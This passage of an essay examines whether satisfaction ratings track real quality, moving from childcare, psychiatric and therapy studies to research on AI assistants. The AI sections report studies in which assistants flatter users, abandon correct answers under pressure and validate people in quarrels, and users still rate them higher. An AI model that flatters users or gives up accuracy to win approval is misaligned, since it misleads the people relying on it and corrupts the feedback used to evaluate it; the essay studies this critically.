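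Parents also missed useful signs of quality. Centres that accepted stricter standards in return for public money had better classrooms, but parents there gave lower ratings relative to the observers' scores. Minority parents overrated a room by about 0.8 points more when its teachers shared their race. Almost all the observers were White women, so they might have undervalued those rooms. Mocan found no evidence that they scored rooms with all-minority staff lower, after allowing for staffing and other characteristics. That makes observer bias less likely, but a parent may still have noticed something the scale did not cover, such as how a teacher spoke to the child about home.

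### Satisfaction and learning in Louisiana

Parents may know their child's preschool well but care about different things from observers. Researchers in Louisiana tested this in the 2014–15 school year by collecting a wider range of information about publicly funded preschools, where most families had low incomes. Observers visited each classroom about four times and scored it on CLASS. The researchers recorded opening hours, transport, summer care and whether any families paid, and they tested a dozen randomly chosen children per class in autumn and spring. In spring, 636 parents said how satisfied they were and whether they would choose the programme again.

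About 69 per cent of parents were very satisfied. The researchers tested 64 associations between programme features and the two satisfaction questions. Two were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. Together, the features accounted for only 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in parents' answers. In classes where children's average gains were one standard deviation larger, the share of very satisfied parents was 2 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to 6.

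That interval rules out a strong relationship between satisfaction and learning, but not a weak one. The preschools also differed less from one another than a town's nurseries usually do, because most were free and closely regulated, and such small differences are hard for anyone to notice.

Parents' answers matched the outside measures slightly better when they had to choose the two things they liked most about the programme, which let them rank its features without criticising it. They picked convenience more often where the day was longer, and learning more often where the teacher had a postgraduate qualification. When the researchers asked about each feature separately, between 63 and 79 per cent of parents strongly agreed that their programme had it, and those answers had almost no connection with the outside measures. Even the ratings for convenient hours were unrelated to how long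 the programme was open, although a parent who works nights may reasonably find a ten-hour day inconvenient.

Kindergarten parents in Ecuador judged teachers more accurately. Araujo, Carneiro and colleagues (2016), in *Teacher Quality and Learning Outcomes in Kindergarten*, studied schools that assigned children to teachers by a rule that was close to random. Parents gave higher ratings to teachers whose classes learned more and to teachers with higher CLASS scores. The study compared teachers within the same school, so location, price and opening hours could not obscure differences in teaching. It also covered thousands of children, which made a modest relationship easier to detect.

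### Can't see, don't mind or had no choice?

The larger gap on hidden features suggests that parents overrate care partly because they cannot see it. Mocan also found that parents whose children attended for at least nine hours a week were more accurate than those who used the centre less. But parents who dropped in unannounced were less accurate, overrating the care by a further 0.27 points. This suggests that a lack of opportunity to observe is not the whole explanation. Perhaps parents who find the room calm on one visit become too confident about other days, or centres that welcome such visits win parents' trust in general.

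When asked, parents seem to value the same things as the experts. At least 60 per cent of preschool parents called nearly every ECERS feature very important, the main exceptions being block play (53 per cent) and sand and water play (37 per cent). Mocan concedes that such answers do not commit parents to anything. A parent can call well-supervised naps very important and still choose the centre beside the railway station. He also argues that a convenient location gives parents no reason to inflate their rating of the snacks, but a halo effect could still inflate it. The Louisiana results are stronger evidence against the explanation that parents value different things, because the researchers measured practical features directly and those did not predict satisfaction either. However, the researchers did not measure the distance from each family's home or whether the hours fitted the parents'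 shifts.

Cryer and Burchinal found that the more parents valued a feature, the further their rating exceeded the observers'. This may be because a parent who thinks safety matters most finds it painful to conclude that the nursery is unsafe, particularly if she has to leave her child there again the next day. Parents' limited view of the care does not obviously explain the pattern.

A parent's rating may also depend on what else was available. Someone whose only alternative to a mediocre centre was having no job can be truthfully satisfied with the centre. *Family income, parent education, and perceived constraints* (Torquati, Raikes and colleagues, 2011) compared observations of child care programmes in four Midwestern states with ratings from 1,313 parents. Programmes with more educated parents tended to provide better care, but more educated parents tended to rate care lower. Higher expectations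 or having seen better alternatives would produce this pattern. A city that ranked its nurseries by parents' satisfaction could therefore penalise those with demanding parents, even if every parent noticed when care improved. None of these studies compared each parent's rating with the other places the family could have afforded and reached, which would be the best test of whether alternatives affect ratings.

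### Parents' reviews online

ASU News' *Turning to Yelp for child care help* (2018) reports that, in a study of 40 US cities, 76 per cent of Yelp's child care reviews gave five stars. The figure was about 80 per cent in Los Angeles and 44 per cent in Oklahoma City. The gap may reflect differences in the nurseries, the reviewers or both, and a national table of average ratings would not separate them.

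The Yelp study, *What do parents value in a child care provider?*, reports in its abstract that reviews most often discussed safety, the learning environment and how teachers treated the children. Lower-income reviewers were more likely to comment on price and access, and higher-income reviewers on the learning environment.

In Georgia, Child Trends' *Google and Yelp Reviews as a Window into Public Perceptions* compared reviews of 979 providers with the state's star ratings and found a statistically significant relationship. In a sample that large, any correlation above about 0.06 is significant, so significance alone does not show that the reviews are a good guide. Over half of the positive reviews mentioned warmth, compared with 11 per cent of the negative ones. The most common theme in negative reviews was convenience, so a low average may come from parents who disliked the opening hours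 rather than the teachers.

Average ratings can be informative even when single ones say almost nothing. Suppose that real differences between nurseries account for 5 per cent of the variation in parents' ratings, and the rest is personal taste and luck. For an average of *n* parents, the share that reflects the nursery is

0.05*n* / (1 + 0.05(*n* − 1))

With 10 parents it is 0.34, and with 50 it is 0.72, so the Louisiana and Georgia results may be compatible. But as with value-added, averaging does not remove errors that the parents share, such as when the same director has charmed all fifty.

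If parents' ratings agree with a state's official star ratings, that is also weaker evidence that parents can judge care than if they agree with children's progress. Cannon and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of state rating systems and generally found no consistent relationship between a programme's stars and how its children developed.

### When families answer for patients

Young people on psychiatric wards, unlike children in nurseries, are old enough to rate their own care, so their ratings can be compared with their families'. For *Patient- and family-reported satisfaction in child and adolescent psychiatric inpatient care*, Yamamoto and Usami (2026) surveyed patients aged 8 to 15 and their families after discharge from a Japanese ward where the average stay was over seven months. On a scale from 1 to 10, families rated the care 8.14 and patients rated it 6.27. About a quarter of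 family members gave the maximum score, but only one of the 26 patients did.

The gap between family and patient ratings varied by staff role. Among family members, 98 per cent found the psychiatrists useful, compared with 69 per cent of patients. But patients rated the social workers, psychologists and teachers at least as favourably as their families did. Parents deal with the psychiatrist and may be relieved that their child is safe, while the child lives with the ward's rules for months and sees much more of the other staff.

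The survey is small, and only 43 per cent of patients replied, compared with 85 per cent of families, so the children who answered may not be typical. Most replies were also anonymous and unlinked. Still, a much larger German study that Yamamoto and Usami describe found a difference in the same direction. Parents were generally more satisfied than adolescents, and 815 matched pairs agreed only moderately. Yamamoto and Usami also cite research in which adolescents' ratings were related to treatment outcomes more often than their parents' ratings were. A hospital that surveys only parents may therefore get more replies and higher scores but learn less about the treatment.

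Nursing homes often have to ask families about care because many residents have dementia. In the United States, officials also give each home one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and clinical measures. *The Nursing Home Five Star Rating* (Williams, Straker and Applebaum, 2016) compared these stars with surveys of residents and families in Ohio and found only weak agreement between them. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because stars are a poor measure of whether the food is good or the staff are kind, which matters a great deal to someone who will live there for years. Relatives who visit can judge these things fairly well, but they may not know how many nurses work when they are not there.

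Ryskina and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Online Consumer Reviews of Skilled Nursing Facilities With Patient Rehospitalization Rates*, found that nursing homes with better Yelp ratings sent slightly fewer patients back to hospital. As with hospitals, good management could produce both a more pleasant stay and fewer readmissions.

Home care clients see the care they receive, so they can report whether the carer arrived on time, stayed for the full visit and was gentle. They may still not notice what the carer leaves out. If a carer fails to check for the first signs of a pressure sore, the visit is shorter and more comfortable, and the sore appears a week later.

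### Satisfaction and symptoms in therapy

Satisfaction with psychotherapy is different from improvement, even though feeling better is often the purpose of treatment and clients should be well placed to judge it. *Clinical Outcome, Consumer Satisfaction, and Ad Hoc Ratings of Improvement in Children's Mental Health* (Lambert, Salzer and Bickman, 1998) measured young people's symptoms before and after treatment and found that satisfaction had almost no relationship with the change. Satisfaction was more closely related to whether people said afterwards that there had been an improvement, which suggests that answers to "did it help?" partly reflect how much people liked the treatment.

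A project for military families at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, showed the same split between satisfaction and outcomes across a whole service. The army paid for a generous, well-coordinated range of mental health care for children. *A Continuum of Care* (Bickman, 1996) compared nearly a thousand children there and at two bases with ordinary services. Parents at Fort Bragg were more satisfied and their children got more treatment, at considerably higher cost, but the children's symptoms improved no more than elsewhere. Families were not randomly assigned, so some hidden difference between the bases could have masked a benefit. The parents' ratings probably reflected access and courtesy fairly, but would have misled anyone who took them as evidence that the extra treatment worked.

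Surveys of former clients are often very favourable. Seligman (1995), in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, analysed a survey of *Consumer Reports* readers. Of the 426 who recalled feeling very poor when they began therapy, 87 per cent felt at least "so-so" by the time of the survey. But many of them, like many hospital patients, would have improved anyway. Clients can compare how they feel now with how they felt before, but to judge the therapy they would need to know how they would feel now without it, which they cannot observe. Researchers can estimate this for a group by withholding therapy from some people at random.

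### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Boston physician, planned such an experiment in the 1930s. He wanted to know whether a steady friendship with a caring adult could keep boys out of trouble. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police in Cambridge and Somerville, two industrial cities next to Boston, recommended both difficult and average boys. The staff matched the boys in pairs by age, family background, home life and signs of delinquency. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair joined the programme. The other boy supplied information about himself but received nothing from the programme.

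The programme ran from 1939 to 1945 and lasted about five years for a typical boy. Counsellors visited twice a month on average and helped with family problems. More than half the boys received tutoring, over a hundred got medical or psychiatric attention, and about a quarter went to summer camp. Staff also put most of the boys in touch with the Boy Scouts, the YMCA or other local groups. The final sample was 506 boys, 253 in each group.

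In *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects* (1978), Joan McCord traced the men about thirty years after the programme ended. She searched court, hospital and death records and sent out questionnaires. About two-thirds of the treated men who replied said the programme had helped them. Some remembered their counsellors with great affection, and some believed they would have become criminals without the programme.

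The records did not support that belief. As adults, 168 men in each group had been convicted of some crime. Forty-nine of the treated men had committed serious crimes against people or property, compared with 42 in the other group. Treated men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, and they reported more stress-related illness and less satisfying work.

One of the most quoted results is that, among men with a criminal record, 78 per cent of the 182 treated men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67 per cent of the 183 untreated men. But the coin toss made the full groups comparable, not necessarily the men in each group who went on to offend. Among all 253 men in each group, about 56 per cent of the treated and 49 per cent of the untreated had committed at least two crimes, a difference that chance could produce. The evidence that the programme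 failed to prevent crime is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused crime.

The men's gratitude was not necessarily mistaken. Many had known an adult who visited twice a month for years, and that may have been valuable whatever happened later. The programme may also have kept some boys out of prison and led others into bad company, even though its average effect was zero. But a man who wrote that his counsellor had saved him was comparing his life with one he had imagined. He had never met the boy he was paired with, whom a coin toss had left out of the programme, and on average those boys did just as well. The two-thirds figure is also a poor measure of success because only about half of the treated men replied, and those with fond memories may have been more likely to do so.

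In *Cures That Harm* (2003), McCord reported that the apparent harm was concentrated among boys whose families had cooperated with the programme, and that boys who received more intensive help did worse relative to their matched partners. The difference was particularly large for boys who went to summer camp more than once. In *When Interventions Harm* (1999), Dishion, McCord and Poulin suggested that boys at the camps had encouraged one another's bad behaviour. But counsellors did not choose campers at random. They may have sent the boys whose troubles were growing, and matching done years earlier would not account for that.

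A longer follow-up did not confirm one early sign of harm. In McCord's 1978 study, 24 men from each group had died, the treated men at an average age of 32 and the others at 38. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) tracked the participants' deaths for 72 years after the programme, by which time most of the men had died. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention*, they found no significant difference in mortality between the groups, overall or before age 40.

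## Do users' ratings of AI systems reflect accuracy and usefulness?

Like the men who credited their counsellors, people who use an AI assistant don't see what other help they might have got. But AI is much easier to experiment on than counselling. Researchers can give one model several sets of instructions, randomly assign users to a version and see whether the ratings change. Leonard used an observer in a Tanzanian consulting room to make a similar comparison.

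### Accuracy under pressure

Much of this research concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when independent judgement would serve better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one assistant by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and two sycophantic versions to validate the user, one gently and the other almost unconditionally. The baseline had no special instructions.

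The researchers first tested the four versions without human users. All four did about equally well on neutral general-knowledge questions. The researchers then asked them questions from a truthfulness test and had a simulated user keep arguing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Users' satisfaction compared with the objective version |
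|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The 8.7 per cent is unsurprising, since that version was instructed to move towards the user's view. The baseline's 59.6 per cent is more worrying, because it had no instruction to give in. But users were more satisfied with the baseline than with the objective version, and trusted the baseline more (4.26 against 3.73). They also found the objective version the least respectful of all the versions.

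The same instructions made the assistant more accurate in one task and less popular in another, but the study does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The users discussed whether governments should ban single-use plastics, whether a four-day week should be standard and whether social media companies should moderate more strictly. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so no user saw the objective version keep to a fact that the other versions would have abandoned.

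Each version had only about 50 raters, which was enough to detect a half-point gap, but a quarter-point gap between the baseline and the sycophantic versions could have gone undetected. Their similar scores are therefore weak evidence that extra flattery does not raise approval.

In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using feedback from one version of the AI. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. Based on the estimates, any difference from the baseline is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But another AI model graded the emails, and a simple message about the wrong headphones leaves little for frank criticism to improve. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to reveal much.

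### Agreement or manner?

Users might have disliked the objective version because it disagreed with them or because it sounded cold, and Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both at once. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) separated the two better in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave an assistant a position on a debatable topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, and an extroverted or introverted personality. They assigned 1,000 people to these versions at random, regardless of their own views.

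An assistant arguing for space exploration thus talked to both supporters and opponents, following the same instructions about its manner. People who shared its opinion rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Manner could still explain some of this, since even a polite assistant may sound more combative when the user disagrees. Sharing the user's personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less competent and trustworthy. Agreeing with the user's opinion therefore seems to raise ratings in itself.

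Marking down an assistant that disagrees is not necessarily irrational. Someone who is confident of a fact has some reason to doubt anyone who denies it. The trouble is that an error in the user's belief then becomes an error in the rating. Suppose a user is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and approves of any answer that matches their own belief. An assistant that always agrees is also right 80 per cent of the time and wins approval every time. Another assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the user. It agrees with the user when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

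0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

of cases. The more accurate assistant therefore wins approval only 74 per cent of the time. A user who checked the answers would reach the opposite ranking, but people often consult an assistant because they cannot easily check.

### Medical answers

In medicine, most users cannot check whether an answer is accurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants judged answers to medical questions but could not tell which came from doctors and which from AI. They rated the AI answers about the same as the doctors' or better for validity, trustworthiness and satisfaction. Even low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher on average than the doctors' answers, although that difference could be due to chance.

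Accuracy may still have affected the ratings. The highly accurate AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers on most measures, while the inaccurate ones did not. But to tell whether people preferred accurate AI answers to inaccurate ones, the two sets must be compared directly. Even if people rated them almost identically, the difference from the doctors' scores could be statistically significant for only one set.

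The scores for inaccurate answers are the more important finding for anyone using ratings as a safety check. A patient who reads a fluent, complete but mistaken answer may have no reason to give it a low score. Hospital patients' ratings have the same weakness.

### Advice on quarrels

Personal advice often has no correct answer to compare with the rating, so researchers have looked at the effect on the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called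 the lack of bins unfortunate.

The *Science* paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Even one conversation with a sycophantic assistant left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, who were either some of the same people or a similar sample, and its estimates may differ from the published ones. In one experiment, participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. In the other, they recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds.

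The preprint's estimates, on seven-point scales, compare the sycophantic assistant with a non-sycophantic one:

| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Their approval rose along with a change many might not have wanted.

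The imagined quarrels make it easier to tell whether the change was harmful, because the researchers chose cases in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An assistant that told participants they were not in the wrong moved them away from that judgement. The real conflicts are more lifelike, but nobody outside the conversation knew who had behaved badly, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

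The comparison also does not show why people rated the responses as they did. In the imagined quarrels, the non-sycophantic response followed the Reddit verdict and told the person they were wrong. People may have liked the flattery, disliked the criticism, or both. Separating these effects requires an experiment with an assistant that neither agrees nor objects.

### Three weeks of being understood

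*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that had the same instructions on tone but presented several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 391 people who each brought a personal problem, the sycophantic assistant scored higher for emotional support, for recognising the user's strengths and for giving certainty. It scored no higher for information, which covered practical advice and new perspectives.

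Users can evidently distinguish comfort from information when asked about each separately, but a single question about how helpful the assistant was combines the two. In a longer trial with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one did. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice.

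In the longer trial, which lasted three weeks, participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, except for a fourth group that had none. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where unthinking encouragement might do harm. The sycophantic assistant got better ratings, but it made people no more intellectually humble than the neutral one did, and no more likely to feel understood by other people. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70.

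The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the measure is itself a satisfaction rating, which the researchers had classed as exploratory in advance. Participants did not spend less time with others, and the researchers did not record how participants' friends treated them. Someone who has just spent an hour with an assistant that agrees with everything may find a friend less understanding because their standard has changed, even though the friend listens as well as ever.

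Some people still choose a less flattering assistant when they can compare. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups were about equally likely to cite useful advice as their reason. These answers suggest that people preferred the sycophantic assistant for something other than better advice, which a company that counted only the votes would not learn.

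Each trial conversation in this choice experiment lasted three turns, which is hardly long enough for users to find out whether advice works. Someone deciding whether to leave a job, for example, might value the challenging assistant more a month after resigning than during the conversation.

### Thumbs up on Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Claude, unlike experiments, which use paid participants and assistants that researchers have altered. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, including when to send them, and apparently sent them almost word for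 word.

Even the most common type of severe disempowerment potential, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations examined. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it did not arise simply because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

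But the study did not test how the same people would have rated a more careful reply to the same request. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a new boyfriend may be grateful for almost any detailed answer. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation, which might have contained one troubling reply among twenty good ones. These users did not generally object to such conversations, but the troubling part may not have caused their approval.

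Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values. In many of the latter cases, users immediately regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

People probably do rate bad advice lower once they discover it is bad, but the way the researchers identified these cases almost guarantees that result. Their software could recognise a harmful action mainly because the user complained about it in the same conversation, and a false belief because the user expressed agreement, sometimes with thanks. Users who complained would naturally tend to give a thumbs down, and those who said thanks a thumbs up. The harmful actions would not include cases where a user sent an unwise message and regretted it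 the next week.

### Do people know whether AI helped them?

Rating an AI system's usefulness involves comparing work done with it to work done unaided. Contractor and Reyes (2026) measured both in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half the laboratory sessions allowed AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

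Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it on the first test, and 3.9 points higher on a second test a week later. Afterwards, Contractor and Reyes asked all the students how much AI had changed their second test score, or would have changed it. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9.

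The contrast suggests that experience corrects inflated expectations, but the second group's accuracy may be partly luck. Many of them said that AI had made no difference, which is nearly right whenever the effect is small. The measured effect is also uncertain, since a plain comparison of two groups this size would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. That leaves unclear whether the experienced students were too optimistic or too cautious, but it firmly rules out the other group's 25.5. Even if the group's average was accurate, individual students may not have known how much AI had helped them.

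Among the AI users, 9 per cent had ChatGPT do the work for them instead of explaining the material. Their first essays scored 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later, writing unaided, they scored 0.14 below. The exact figures mean little, because there were probably only about seven such students and they had chosen to work this way. Still, anyone who judged ChatGPT as a teacher by the essays it produced would have overrated it. In the experiment as a whole, 88 per cent of users called AI helpful for the task, but they could have meant the essay, the learning or both.

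In a 2025 experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced software developers misjudged how AI tools affected their speed, even after using them. Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the developers expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster. After the study, the developers believed they had been about 20 per cent faster, when in fact they had been 19 per cent slower. The experiment tested the tools of that time, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how much current ones help. The misjudgement is of more lasting interest because these were professionals judging their own work.

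Perhaps AI made the work feel easier, and the developers mistook that for speed. Enjoyment and performance can rise together, as in the Middlebury experiment, where students with access to AI enjoyed the task somewhat more and also learned more. But people can't tell from the feeling alone whether AI has improved their performance.

### Length, lists and refusals

People say that truth is among the things they want most from AI. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared such statements with ratings, using a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them, from 0 to 100. Being helpful and relevant averaged 90, and being factual and informative averaged 89. The same people then rated answers from up to four AI models to each of their own questions, from 1 to 100.

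Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question, controlling for the model that wrote each one. The table shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the question | +3.7 |
| Lists, headings and bold text | +1.9 |
| Few defects, such as broken-off text or repetition | +1.6 |
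| Warnings and caveats | about 0 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

A person's best and worst ratings for one question typically differed by 52 points. An answer one standard deviation longer gained only about a tenth of that gap. All the measured features, together with the model and the order of the answers, explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings between answers to the same question.

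Users who preferred longer answers may have wanted more information rather than padding. Half of the answers had no more than 57 words, and at that length another paragraph may well contain something the user needs. About 24 per cent of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, compared with 7 per cent who asked for shorter ones. The software that found these requests missed many, so the true shares are probably higher. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, as one would expect if the ratings reflected what they wanted. Assistants now often write much longer answers, and users may not want those to be longer still.

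The more serious concern is that people can mistake length for accuracy. Participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative. Once the researchers controlled for the other features, the density of names and numbers, their rough measure of factual content, had almost no relationship with that perception. The study did not check whether the answers were true, and neither measure establishes this. A long answer may be more informative because it contains more facts, or it may only seem so because it looks carefully prepared.

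People who said they cared relatively more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. But their stated priorities did not, on average, predict a preference for the corresponding features of the text. So a person who says they value facts is probably telling the truth, but they reward an impression of factuality that others share. If a model makes the same false claim convincingly to everyone, other participants' opinions will not reveal the error.

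The low ratings for refusals are also difficult to interpret, because a rating alone does not show whether the refusal was justified. A user who asks how to remove a wine stain and gets a disclaimer has received a useless answer, but a refusal may be the right response when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

### Recipes and repairs

Ratings and performance should agree more closely when users can see how a task is going. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices that guided people step by step through recipes and household repairs. Over a year they collected about 30,000 conversations, of which just over 5,000 ended with a rating from 1 to 5.

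Users who did not start a task gave an average rating of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. The correlation between a user's rating and how far they got through the task was a modest 0.26, but it was the strongest among the 39 features the researchers examined. Users who spent more turns on the opening greeting or on the search for a task tended to give lower ratings, probably because the assistant had misunderstood or could not find what they wanted.

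The link between ratings and progress through a recipe may partly reflect reverse causation or other factors. A user who likes the assistant is more likely to continue, and someone who is only browsing recipes never meant to cook. Reaching the last step also does not prove that the dish was good. Still, users could tell whether the assistant had found the recipe they asked for and whether its next instruction made sense, and ratings tended to be higher when the interaction went well.

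In the other cases where ratings moved with performance, raters could also see for themselves how well the AI had done. Chen and colleagues' raters could see whether an answer addressed their question and whether it broke off in mid-sentence. The Claude users who gave a thumbs down after sending a regrettable message had seen how it turned out. In medicine and personal advice, by contrast, the result may come much later or never become clear. Similarly, what university students would need from a course might become clear only later, or never.

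Outside judges may be judging something different from users, which would make them a poor check on users' ratings. Ferreira and colleagues asked three annotators to read 100 of the Alexa conversations, 20 at each user rating from 1 to 5, and rate them from the user's point of view. The annotators largely agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.70, but their correlation with the users' own ratings was only 0.24. When the researchers reduced the ratings to positive (3 or more) or negative, annotators and users agreed in 61 per cent of cases. An annotator who called every conversation positive would have agreed with the users in 60 per cent.

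The researchers attribute the disagreement to stricter standards among the annotators, who gave an average of 2.7 compared with the users' 3.4. But the 3.4 is the average for all rated conversations. The sample the annotators scored had equal numbers at every rating, so the users' average for it must be 3.0, and the annotators were only about 0.3 points stricter. Strictness alone would also lower all the scores without changing their order, so the annotators must have ranked the conversations differently from the users. This may be because they worked from transcripts, which can show that the assistant misheard a request twice, but not that the user was in a hurry, had their hands full or was delighted with the result.

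## Why do approval and effectiveness come apart?

Someone who cooks from an Alexa recipe finds out the same evening whether it worked, while a dental patient may never find out whether a tooth needed its crown. Ratings can mislead in either case, but for different reasons, and the reason matters because asking more people corrects only some errors.

### Quality that the buyer never sees

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Drivers already know what petrol is like, shoppers can inspect clothes before they pay, and drinkers learn about a wine once they have opened it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even afterwards.

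*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives car repairs and operations as typical cases. New brake shoes work just as well even if the old ones had years left, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix cannot tell that it was healthy. Bad results can also mislead. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed anything.

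Raters who cannot observe the quality of a service may judge it by what they can observe, as parents did when a nursery had an articulate director. The rating then depends very little on the behaviour it is meant to reward.

Competition does not necessarily solve the problem. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a market whose customers cannot assess the service before or after they buy it, and find no equilibrium without fraud. The model's sellers cheat when it is profitable, which most nurses and teachers presumably don't do, but customers who cannot detect fraud also cannot detect honest mistakes.

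Hidden quality should matter less where failure is obvious. A driver can tell that a repair failed if the car still won't start, but cannot tell whether a car that does start needed all its new parts. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) accordingly claim only that buyers often cannot verify what they received. A garage's ratings should be a better guide to whether it fixes cars than to whether it avoids unnecessary repairs.

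### Effort now, benefit later

Hard work can be unpleasant at the time, and its benefits may not show until after the rating. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) examines how effort affects students' judgement in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. For two classes in the twelfth week, the researchers randomly split the students between two rooms, each with an instructor the students had not met. In the class on static equilibrium, one instructor used active teaching and the other lectured. The instructors swapped methods for the class on fluids, so each of the 149 students had one class of each kind.

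Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor worked through the sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor showed them the same solution. Afterwards, students said how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

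Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but reported 0.56 standard deviations less learning. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the average student in an active class outscored about 68 per cent of the lecture students but reported less learning than about 71 per cent of them. Students also rated the instruction in the lectures higher and wanted more strongly to have all their physics classes taught that way.

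The students took the test straight after the survey, so they had already learned the material when they underrated their learning. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of effort from that of a long wait for results. In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the active classes disjointed and 14 described frustration or confusion, but none complained about working in groups. The students seem to have taken the struggle as a sign that they were learning badly. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) review evidence that people often misjudge their own progress because they misunderstand how learning works.

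But active teaching does not always feel worse. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used nearly the same design with 146 second-year medical students in Houston, who learned about high blood pressure one day and how to read electrocardiograms the next. In the active sessions, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test and reported 0.56 standard deviations more learning. The difference in reported learning is as large as the one at Harvard, but in the opposite direction.

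The medical students may have struggled less. They discussed each multiple-choice question for a minute or two before the instructor explained it, whereas the Harvard students worked on problems they did not initially know how to solve. The medical students had also learned in teams during their first year, and the Harvard lecturers had deliberately made their lectures as smooth as possible. Neither study varied these conditions, so any of them could explain the difference.

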